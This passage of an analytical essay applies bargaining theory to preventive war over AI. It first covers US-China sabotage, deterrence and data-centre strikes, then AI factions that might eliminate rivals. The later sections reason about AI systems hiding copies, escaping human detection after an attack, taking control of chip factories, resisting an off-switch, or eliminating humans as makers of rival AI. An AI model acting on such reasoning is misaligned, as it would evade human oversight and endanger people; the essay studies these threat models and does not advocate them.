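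States may also come to sabotage each other regularly, instead of keeping the peace by threatening to do so. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of AI superweapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the model less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

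### Why the threat may fail

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, responded to the proposal. Mazarr repeats its main objections in his later essay. AI progress, they argue, has no obvious threshold at which a rival should attack, and intelligence about it is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that expects an attack might also hurry to finish first.

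Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), both sides would have to watch each other constantly for signs of a breakthrough, and Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be able to strike first successfully.

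Delaney, who had earlier criticised the proposal with his colleague Peter Wildeford, collects arguments on both sides in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He notes that a vague threat can deter. NATO has no precise public rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably take more risks if it knew NATO never would. China could also signal its limits by starting with small cyberattacks. In addition, most of the chips used for training are still in a few large sites.

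Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect that, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. He also sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not. These are one researcher's guesses, but even a fraction of that 17 per cent risk would be a serious drawback in a policy meant to prevent war.

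The threat could also become more dangerous as computer security improves. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A state that had fallen behind would then have to choose between bombing its rival and accepting the rival's lead.

The critics are convincing about bombing, but less so about secret sabotage, which states have often used against rival weapons programmes. Sabotage is cheaper than bombing and less likely to start a war, but it deters poorly if the target thinks its training run failed by accident. The target can also usually repair the damage and try again.

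### Bombing data centres

Iran has already shown that data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon confirmed all three incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks interrupted banking, payments and other services, Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* describes them as possibly the first wartime attacks on such sites.

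In September Amazon still could not restore its damaged Bahrain site or one of its data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, so later fighting may explain some of the delay. The attacks also made the Gulf a riskier place to build. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge data centre planned in Abu Dhabi.

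But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not launching a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. With the war under way and its supreme leader dead, it had less to fear from escalation than a country at peace would. The data centres belonged to an American company but were in small nearby countries without nuclear weapons. Destroying enough sites in the United States or China to stop either from building AGI would be far harder, and the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

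Even so, American analysts have begun to discuss attacks of this kind. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. In the summary, Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse how they could keep China from building AGI and at what point they should act, but he does not mention strikes. He also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would give the United States an alternative to fighting.

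News coverage focused on bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, so he wants the government to study them as one option but does not recommend carrying them out. But Chinese officials can also read this coverage, and public planning of this kind could lead them to hide their data centres or prepare their own attacks.

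### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state that fell behind?

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why states fight over power shifts, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. A successful first strike would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, and the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

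If he is right, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal has much less reason to attack, because falling behind might make it poorer and weaker but would not threaten its survival. An attack could also destroy far more than it saved. In the earlier example of a province worth 10, a declining side with a 60 per cent chance of winning could justify a destructive war to avoid a bad peace. If the war became nuclear and did that side damage worth 10, fighting would be worth 6 − 10 = −4, which is worse than giving up the whole province.

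Fearon's case is stronger for a large, well-hidden arsenal than for a small one, and it may not reassure a government that fears an unknown weapon. Rendall and his co-authors warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government might also start with a cyberattack or a single act of sabotage, wrongly expecting the conflict to stay limited.

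Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by hiding or reinforcing facilities. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which is harder when the victim cannot prove who attacked or when the damage is too small to justify a war. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, perhaps by sharing technology or letting the rival see what a project is doing.

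Denial conflicts with MAIM, because states cannot deter a project that they cannot sabotage. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM have reason to leave data centres exposed to foreign hackers, while its opponents have reason to protect them as well as they can. Mazarr favours protection, along with a formal American promise not to attack Chinese AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, instead of relying on winning the race.

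Protection seems the better policy, partly because it also works against criminals and terrorists. The most dangerous time may be while a state is still building its defences, because a rival that expects to lose its ability to stop an AI project may want to attack while it still can. Rubio made a similar argument about Iran when he said the United States had to attack before Iran crossed its "line of immunity".

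### Promises of restraint

The United States could instead try to convince other countries that they would be safe even if it gained a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it might promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to use AI to threaten their survival. It could make the promise publicly, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow.

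Such promises weaken as the country making them grows more powerful. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of trade and reputation by breaking one, but gain 200 by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. The loss might also shrink, because a dominant country has less need of other countries' trust. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

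The "type shift problem" is that a country's intentions can change. One president might make a promise sincerely and the next might ignore it. If each new government had a 90 per cent chance of being as restrained as the last, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that the next four all were. The prospect of overwhelming power might also change what the leaders who made the promise want. A binding promise would therefore have to make it difficult or impossible for the country to trample others, and most ways to do this depend on technology that does not exist yet.

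Still, the promise could prevent an attack even if the rival does not fully trust it. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose the rival would attack if it thought the danger was above 35 per cent. If it is certain of the first two, the United States must convince it that the chance of hostile use is below 35 per cent. If it thinks each of the first two is only 70 per cent likely, the danger is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the chance of hostile use, so the United States only has to convince it that this chance is below about 71 per cent. A modest promise could be enough, as long as the rival remains unsure how powerful AI will become.

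China seems unsure for now how important AGI is. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This is probably the best reason to think China will not attack soon. American leaders are not helping to preserve this view. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives a country that believes him more reason to fear losing. But Trump also discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

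## Would AI systems that fear being overtaken eliminate rivals at a loss?

If the United States and China fought over AI, governments would decide when to start and what peace terms to accept. AI systems might one day make such decisions themselves. Suppose an AI faction, meaning one or more systems acting together for shared goals, controls a lot of computing power and expects another faction to overtake it. It might destroy or absorb the other faction even if doing so left it with less than it had before.

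No AI systems have fought such a war, so any answer relies on theory about states. The bargaining model applies fairly well because its arithmetic requires two parties, whether or not they are states, that pursue their goals consistently, weigh the future against the present and cannot force each other to keep promises. Its conclusions follow for AI factions that fit this description, but whether they will fit it is a guess. The history of 1914 and 1941 applies less well, since much of it concerns quarrelling allies, domestic politics and frightened men.

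In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives reasons to expect AI systems with goals that conflict with other parties' goals. Companies want AI that can carry out long plans, but training shapes its goals only indirectly, so the goals may not be the ones developers intended. More resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so systems with different goals may compete for the same computers. Goldstein also imagines how AI systems could learn to act together. They might begin with labor strikes at the companies that employ them, then pool money for research, and eventually pay for a common police force through taxes.

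One reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither people nor AI systems are likely to form a single party. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. A war between AI factions would likewise require only two powerful groups, and other systems could stay out of it.

### Who can strike in time?

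Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled whether the first powerful AI system would eliminate the second or have to live with it. They assume that the first system wants to stop any rival from becoming strong enough to obstruct its plans. The second system starts developing later. Once each has developed far enough to act on its own, it can prepare an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, while a finished defence stops every attack. The first system therefore prevails if

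attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second system is ten days behind and needs five days to prepare its defence. It will be safe 15 days after the first system becomes able to act, so an attack that takes 12 days to prepare will succeed and one that takes 20 will fail. Development time does not affect this result because it is the same for both systems in the model. The lag gives the attacker an advantage, since a defender that prepares just as fast still finishes later.

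Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to their possible orders, from shortest to longest. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the first system prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
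| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

If the attack takes less time than at least one of the lag and the defence, it is bound to succeed. The probabilities of the four cases where this holds add up to 0.92. If the attack takes longest, it may still succeed, because the lag and the defence together can last longer than the attack. So 0.92 is a lower bound on the chance that the first system could prevail, given these illustrative probabilities.

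They also work out two cases in which each time follows a bell curve. In one, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3 (the choice of unit doesn't matter). The defender is ready 57 days too late on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 days, so the first system's chance of prevailing is very close to 1. In the other case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3. The defender is ready 12 days early on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the first system's chance is about 0.003.

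Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, at least at first. Suppose a system's software has ten security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The chance that they find the same one is one in ten, so the attacker will probably get in. But if both have time to find all ten, the defender can repair them all and keep the attacker out. More effort on both sides may therefore eventually favour defence. Defence should catch up sooner if many projects are developing similar systems, and later if progress comes in unpredictable jumps.

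### Where would the wish to attack come from?

The simple model assumes that the first system will attack as soon as it can. It leaves out the losses from the war and what would remain afterwards, so it can show that an attack would succeed but not that it would be worthwhile.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein partly deal with this in later versions of the model, in which each system compares the values of victory, failure and peace. Suppose the first system values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in three. If a failed attack is worth 0 instead, its chance must be above 60 per cent. If peace is also worth 95, it should not attack even with a 92 per cent chance of winning.

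They expect that the first system would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. This depends on their view that victory would be worth far more than peace, because the rival might obstruct the first system's plans, and might one day surpass it and attack. That is a preventive motive, but the model assumes how strong it is. The model includes the resources a system diverts to an attack, but not what a successful war would destroy.

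It is also unclear which system has the motive. In the simple model, the first system's chance of winning drops from certainty to zero on the day the second finishes its defence. Bargaining theory treats such sudden shifts as especially dangerous. But a rival that can only defend itself is no threat, so the first system has a preventive motive only if it also expects the second to become able to attack it or make demands. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that if both systems' capabilities keep growing steadily, the leader's chance of winning a war would stay the same or rise. A leader that expected this would have no preventive reason to hurry.

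The second system would then be the one with reason to fear the future. But its attack would succeed only if the attack time plus the lag were shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader might strike first. A preventive attack therefore seems most likely from a leader whose progress is slowing while its rival's is speeding up.

### Why patience makes small declines dangerous

The bargaining model can provide the missing motive. Suppose two factions dispute a group of data centres instead of a province, and the data centres are again worth 1 a year. The declining faction's chance of winning a war will fall from 60 per cent now to 55 per cent next year. A war would cost it a fifth of the total present value of the data centres, and the rising faction sets the terms of peace.

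| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the data centres | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of the war | 2 | 20 |
| Fighting now | 6 − 2 = 4 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Best possible peace | 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 2) = 4.15 | 1 + 0.99 × (55 − 20) = 35.65 |

The more patient faction attacks and the less patient one does not, although both face the same odds and relative cost of war. Before power shifts, the rising side can offer at most one year's benefits. Those are worth a tenth of everything at stake to the less patient faction but only a hundredth to the more patient one, which is far too little to make up for a permanent loss of bargaining power. With a discount factor of 0.99, the declining faction attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about seven at 0.9.

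As with the province, the numbers are the same if the declining faction already controls everything in dispute. The war would then be a net economic loss.

Nobody knows how patient AI systems would be. One with a long-term goal and no natural lifespan might care about the distant future almost as much as the present. But if it expected its developers to replace it soon, it might not care much about next year. If it has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, and its discount factor is therefore 0.5, fighting in the example is worth 0.8 and peace is worth up to 1.35. This argument for restraint fails if winning the war would also prevent the replacement.

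The speed of a power shift may matter more than a faction's patience. A rapid shift encourages attack, as patience does, because it limits how much the rising side can concede before the balance changes. If the shift takes a week instead of a year, the rising side can hand over only a week's benefits. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a weekly one of about 0.998, so even a fairly impatient faction would have reason to attack over a small but permanent shift.

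For patient factions, the decision to attack depends almost entirely on which side keeps the savings from avoiding war, so who sets the terms matters even more than in the earlier example. If the declining faction makes the offers and its rival would also lose 20 in a war, peace at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth up to 75.25 to the declining faction, well above the 40 it expects from fighting. Its chance of winning would have to fall by about 41 percentage points before it attacked.

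### How AI factions might differ from states

Rapid growth mostly favours attack. Goldstein expects AI to keep improving as developers use more data and computing power, and sometimes to gain an ability suddenly. A declining faction might then have little time to find allies or negotiate. Limits on growth are also hard to agree on, because any compromise that allows a system even slight self-improvement also lets it gain some power. But rapid growth can favour restraint if the lead changes often, because the declining faction may expect to catch up.

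Hidden capability can make war more or less likely. Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and that people and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If both sides overestimate their chances, no deal may satisfy both, as in the $100 game. Two AI factions might misjudge each other less than people and AI would, especially if similar training had taught them to reason similarly.

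Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that uncertainty can also prevent an attack. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to build a defence first, because its rival may strike while the system is still preparing. They explain that this reverses the usual view that better information makes peace easier because the usual view assumes the two sides can bargain, while their model assumes they can't. Hidden capability is therefore more dangerous when the two sides could otherwise reach a deal.

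An AI system that is easy to copy is harder to eliminate, because its copies are files that can be stored almost anywhere. If a rival has 20 hidden copies and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each, the attacker has only about a 36 per cent chance of finding them all. A surviving copy could rebuild, and it would have good evidence that the attacker intends to destroy it. The attacker would have suffered the losses of war and still have the same reason to fight. This should discourage attacks, unless the attacker mainly wants to gain time.

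Copying also makes seizing a rival's computers more attractive than destroying them. A stored copy can do nothing without a computer to run on, so an attacker could limit the danger by controlling enough of the world's computing power. Seizure would often make the victor richer, because computers don't resist occupation as people do and the victor could run copies of itself on them immediately. A war for safety at a net economic loss is more likely if the fighting would wreck the computers, or if the attacker couldn't capture them and had to destroy them quickly.

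An AI faction may also have no population to protect. A government that attacks risks its own citizens' lives, which is one reason deterrence works. Goldstein worries more about how this would affect a war already under way. Armies often spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose, but he sees no obvious equivalent that people could offer to spare in a war with AI. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is better only if a side thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

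Two AI factions would be more alike, and each might agree to spare the other's data centres. Many data centres are in or near cities, so attacks on them could kill people, but the factions might not count those deaths as a loss. Having no civilians of their own to lose therefore makes the factions more likely to attack, though this effect is weaker while they need people to supply them with electricity and chips.

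### Goals that a system can satisfy

AI systems with modest goals have less to gain from conquest, but they can find a war for safety more attractive. Some people hope that such systems would have no reason to conquer anyone, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend goals with an upper limit because they reduce the benefit of eliminating every rival.

The table gives the chance of victory that each of three AI systems needs before it attacks. The first system values every unit of resources equally. The second values resources according to their square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. The third needs 10 units and has no use for more. In each case, a war would leave the winner with 80 units and the loser with none.

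| | Peace gives it 50 units safely | It has 100 units but a 30% chance of losing them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Square root | 79% | 78% |
| Needs only 10 units | Never attacks | 70% |

The system with the smallest needs never attacks if peace is safe. But if peace is dangerous, it will attack at lower odds of winning than any other system. It cares only about its chance of keeping what it needs, and it can lose 20 units in a war and still have enough. Hobbes describes people who would happily live within modest bounds but expand for the same reason. Goals with diminishing returns therefore favour restraint only if the system also feels secure.

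Two AI systems with unlimited goals can still compromise by dividing resources. *Conflict*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, however, lists indivisible stakes as a possible cause of conflict between AI agents. One example might be whose goals a single, much more powerful successor will have. Powell argues that two sides could draw lots for such a prize, so the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, which is the same commitment problem as before.

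### People as makers of rival AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two of the best-known writers to warn that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argue that it could have a preventive motive for eliminating people. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, people could threaten an artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by building a second ASI with a different set of goals". MIRI thinks the first ASI would probably eliminate all rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so. This argument applies even if people are not dangerous themselves, because they might build something that is.

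*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument. It also suggests that destroying humanity would probably be easier for a superintelligence than securing all its infrastructure against the next superintelligence people built.

Whether a system would attack depends heavily on how easy it is to eliminate its rivals. A system that wants only to keep what it has would attack only if the danger from rivals exceeded the chance of failure plus the share of its resources it would lose. If a superintelligence had a 99 per cent chance of success and would lose 1 per cent of its resources, any danger above 2 per cent from future rivals would be enough. If it still needed people to run power stations and chip factories, its chance of success might be 80 per cent and its losses 30 per cent, so the danger would have to exceed 50 per cent.

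A superintelligence could also remove this danger without killing anyone. Building a rival takes large numbers of advanced chips, so controlling the chip factories and the biggest data centres might be enough to stop people from building one. Preventive reasoning therefore gives such a system a motive to take control of AI development. It gives a motive to kill people only if killing them takes fewer resources or is more reliable than supervising them. That might be true for a system vastly more capable than people, but the argument about rivals doesn't establish it.

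MIRI also thinks a superintelligence would want the energy and materials that people need to survive, and might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of building at enormous speed. If either is right, the system's fear of rivals would make little difference to the outcome. MIRI rejects the hope that trade would protect people, because a stronger party may gain more by taking what a weaker one has than by trading with it.

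Goldstein considers an earlier stage, when AI systems have roughly the same power as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a war, so a theory based on the losses from fighting would explain little about their behavior. In the case he considers, people would be the declining side. They would expect AI to keep improving and could not rely on a bargain with it, so they might attack first. AI systems could foresee this and strike pre-emptively. A dispute over an off-switch would be especially hard to settle, because an AI system that accepted one would lose much of its power to resist later demands.

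A second reader doubted that bargaining was the right way to think about the problem and compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison may fit a system that pursues a goal without considering how others will respond. But such a system would not fear being overtaken, so it would have no preventive motive to eliminate rivals.

### What might hold an attacker back?

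A war might destroy both factions. They would probably use chips from the same few factories and depend on the same power grids, and a faction facing defeat might wreck those factories and grids. But heavy losses from war deter the declining side less than it seems, because they also make peace worse for that side. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, the declining side still prefers war until the losses reach 59 of the 100 at stake.

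The answer would change if an attack could destroy only most of the rival. If the rival could hide a few copies able to retaliate after any attack, even a small doubt about finding them all could outweigh the benefit of striking. It is unknown whether AI systems could build a deterrent as reliable as a nuclear submarine. Attacks on computers depend on flaws that the other side can repair, so a means of retaliation that works today may not work next month.

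Coalitions of weaker systems are a better reason to expect restraint. To be the only survivor, an attacker has to defeat every rival before any of them finishes a defence. If it has a 92 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is about 66 per cent with five rivals and 43 per cent with ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that it would have to divide its resources among the attacks, which would lower the odds further. When there are many systems, each also has more potential attackers, and so more reason to put its effort into defence.

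Weaker systems might also join forces against whichever one looked likely to dominate. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) compares this to the balance of power among states, and thinks the outcome depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage in cyberwarfare. An alliance would work best against an attacker that needed months to win. If an attack took hours, the others might not find out until they were under attack themselves.

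The outcomes may not be independent either. If ten systems ran on the same software, a single flaw could expose all of them, and the chance of defeating all ten could stay close to 92 per cent. A few systems with different designs might therefore be safer than many similar ones. States such as Qin's rivals have sometimes failed to unite even when they had years to do it.

People, who own the data centres and can cut the power, would also have a strong reason to shut down an AI system that destroyed another. Suppose an AI system has a 92 per cent chance of defeating its rival, but a 30 per cent chance that people would then detect the attack and shut the attacker down. Its chance of lasting success would be only about 64 per cent. If it would lose everything by failing, it should stay at peace unless it thinks its chance of surviving peacefully is lower than that.

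People would have a reason to intervene even if the attack harmed only AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. If a single system eliminates the others, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with a ruler that does not share its values. If many survive, about a tenth should be on humanity's side, and people may be able to join a coalition with them. They admit that long wars among the surviving systems could still kill human bystanders.

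People would have to notice the attack to intervene. An essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody suggests that the first sign of war between AI systems would be the sudden, unexplained failure of a very advanced one. This is speculation. Software fails for many ordinary reasons, so an attacker might hope to escape blame. The attacker's owners might even protect it if the victim belonged to a competitor or a foreign government.

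Human control is probably the strongest restraint while AI systems still need people to keep them running. It gives a faction that hopes to become independent a reason to wait. But a rival that expects the faction to become independent may attack while it can still persuade people to help.

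## Could AI systems make promises that remove the reason to attack?

A preventive war happens because the rising side cannot commit now to what it will do once it is stronger. AI systems might be able to, since a promise written into their software could control what they do later. In the example of the disputed data centres, suppose the numbers are the same as in the dispute over the province, so the declining faction's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 30 per cent next year and each side would lose 2 out of a total of 10 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining faction and 2 to the rising one. Both would therefore prefer any permanent split that gives the declining faction between 40 and 80 per cent to fighting now.

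If the rising faction promises its rival half, each side gets 5. But next year the rising faction could gain 4 by cutting its rival's share to a tenth, without starting a war. If an enforcer could make the rising faction lose more than 4 for breaking its promise, it would no longer gain by doing so, and the declining faction would have no reason to attack.

The enforcer doesn't have to be perfect. If the promise fails, the declining faction gets its share for one year and a tenth from then on. The last column of the table shows how likely the promise must be to hold for waiting to be better than attacking.

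| Share promised to the declining faction | Worth if kept | Worth if broken | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.4 | 72% |
| 60% | 6 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 70% | 7 | 1.6 | 44% |

A rising faction can make up for weak enforcement by promising more, but a larger promise is more tempting to break. Next year the rising faction would gain 4 by breaking a promise of half, and 6 by breaking a promise of 70 per cent.

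Without enforcement, a promise from a current AI system provides little assurance. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that in simulated workplace chats, larger language models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, not only the person they had made it to.

### Reading each other's code

Two programs can read each other before they act, which two governments cannot do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could solve the prisoner's dilemma. Each side submits a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise attacks. Neither side can gain by changing its program, because the other side's program would then attack.

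This solution is fragile, since two programs that behave identically will fight if they differ by one character. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. Two copies of such a program do cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. With eight types of program that could read each other completely, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. When the programs had only partial information, cooperation generally rose with the amount, except in narrow ranges where they had very little. Factions may therefore not need to reveal everything.

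Reading an unfamiliar program is much harder in practice. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Glass instead had a language model interpret strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player could share a sum equally or keep it all, after the model had read the other player's strategy. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those that would share with it scored highest, and the one that always kept everything scored lowest.

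But every strategy in Glass's tournament played both roles, so a strategy that was greedy when strong did worse when weak as a result. A faction that expects to stay on top for good would not face this penalty. It needs a restraint that still holds after its rival has become weak.

### Sharing control

Joint custody could provide that restraint by ensuring that neither side has sole control of the weapons or computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that stop working without a licence, so that each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. The states would seldom use this veto, but it would give those behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers proposals for training runs that start only after every party has signed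 cryptographically. It also finds that the security now sold to cloud customers is far too weak to resist a state with physical access to the chips.

A model can also be split among many participants so that none of them ever holds the whole, using a method presented in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). The method assumes that any attacker, or group of attackers, owns far less computing power than the network needs. That assumption would not hold for two factions of equal size.

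Joint custody works only if neither side has a secret reserve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that computes a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The rival receives only the fingerprints, and can later demand that a secure facility check the data behind some of them. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device needs no processor that both sides trust, which matters because either side might tamper with such a chip before delivery. But it can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

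The most ambitious method is for both sides to build a new system together and give it the power to enforce their treaty. Jesse Clifton calls this a "value handshake" in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* The new system's goal would be to carry out the treaty, so it would keep enforcing the terms even if one of its makers came to regret them.

### One lasting settlement

*Freeing Thucydides*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of enforcement could end preventive war, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. People can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. Separate states have sometimes created an enforcer for themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution with that much force. They might have stronger guarantees that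 an AI system in charge of weapons would follow fixed rules indefinitely than they could have for any human institution.

For this to work, AI systems must be able to construct the deal, and people must trust them with it. According to the post, trust will probably be the smaller problem, because leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies. The deal also only has to be better than going to war or falling hopelessly behind within months. The factions don't need compatible goals, because two that want opposite things could hold a lottery weighted by their strength instead of fighting.

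*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements would grow quickly into one permanent settlement, because everyone would rather give up force for good than leave the balance of power open to challenge. A single enforcer would then hold a permanent monopoly on force. That could be bad for most people. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders instead of their countries, the leaders of the strongest powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

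Permanence also makes the first bargain harder to reach than the post suggests. A side that can renegotiate in ten years can accept mediocre terms, but if the terms will last forever, even a small improvement is worth holding out for, and each side has a reason to strengthen its position before it signs.

According to the post, although faster change makes commitment problems worse, higher stakes increase the pressure to negotiate. A commenter replied that the fear of losing everything could instead become intolerable, so that "the situation ends in fire". In the bargaining model, higher stakes make no difference if the losses from fighting rise in proportion, but faster shifts in power make war more likely, so the commenter's worry seems justified.

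Enforcement that arrives late may not help at all. Suppose a perfect enforcer will be ready next year, when the declining faction's chance of winning will have dropped to 30 per cent. The rising faction will then be able to bind itself, but it will have no reason to promise more than the tenth its rival would have to accept anyway. Peace is still worth at most 1.9 to the declining faction and fighting now is worth 4, so it should attack today even if it is certain the enforcer is coming.

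The tools for verifying promises may well arrive too late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to six years to develop a way to prove how a model was trained, which would involve rerunning part of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Clifton worries that AI systems may be able to start destructive wars well before they can design trustworthy successors or examine each other's workings. Even systems that could make themselves more transparent might put it off, because a rival could get ahead while they spent time and resources on it.

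### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

Inspection can also fail because an inspector learns too much, a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which one country doubts that another's army is strong. The second country could prove it by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would gain 10 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 15 from an attack on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would gain 10 for certain. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the first, still doubting its strength, may demand too much and cause a war.

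DiGiovanni and Clifton show that programs could avoid this if each could reveal its secrets only to a program that had committed itself to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. They prove that such programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and kept their own secrets. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing, so war is never the only stable result.

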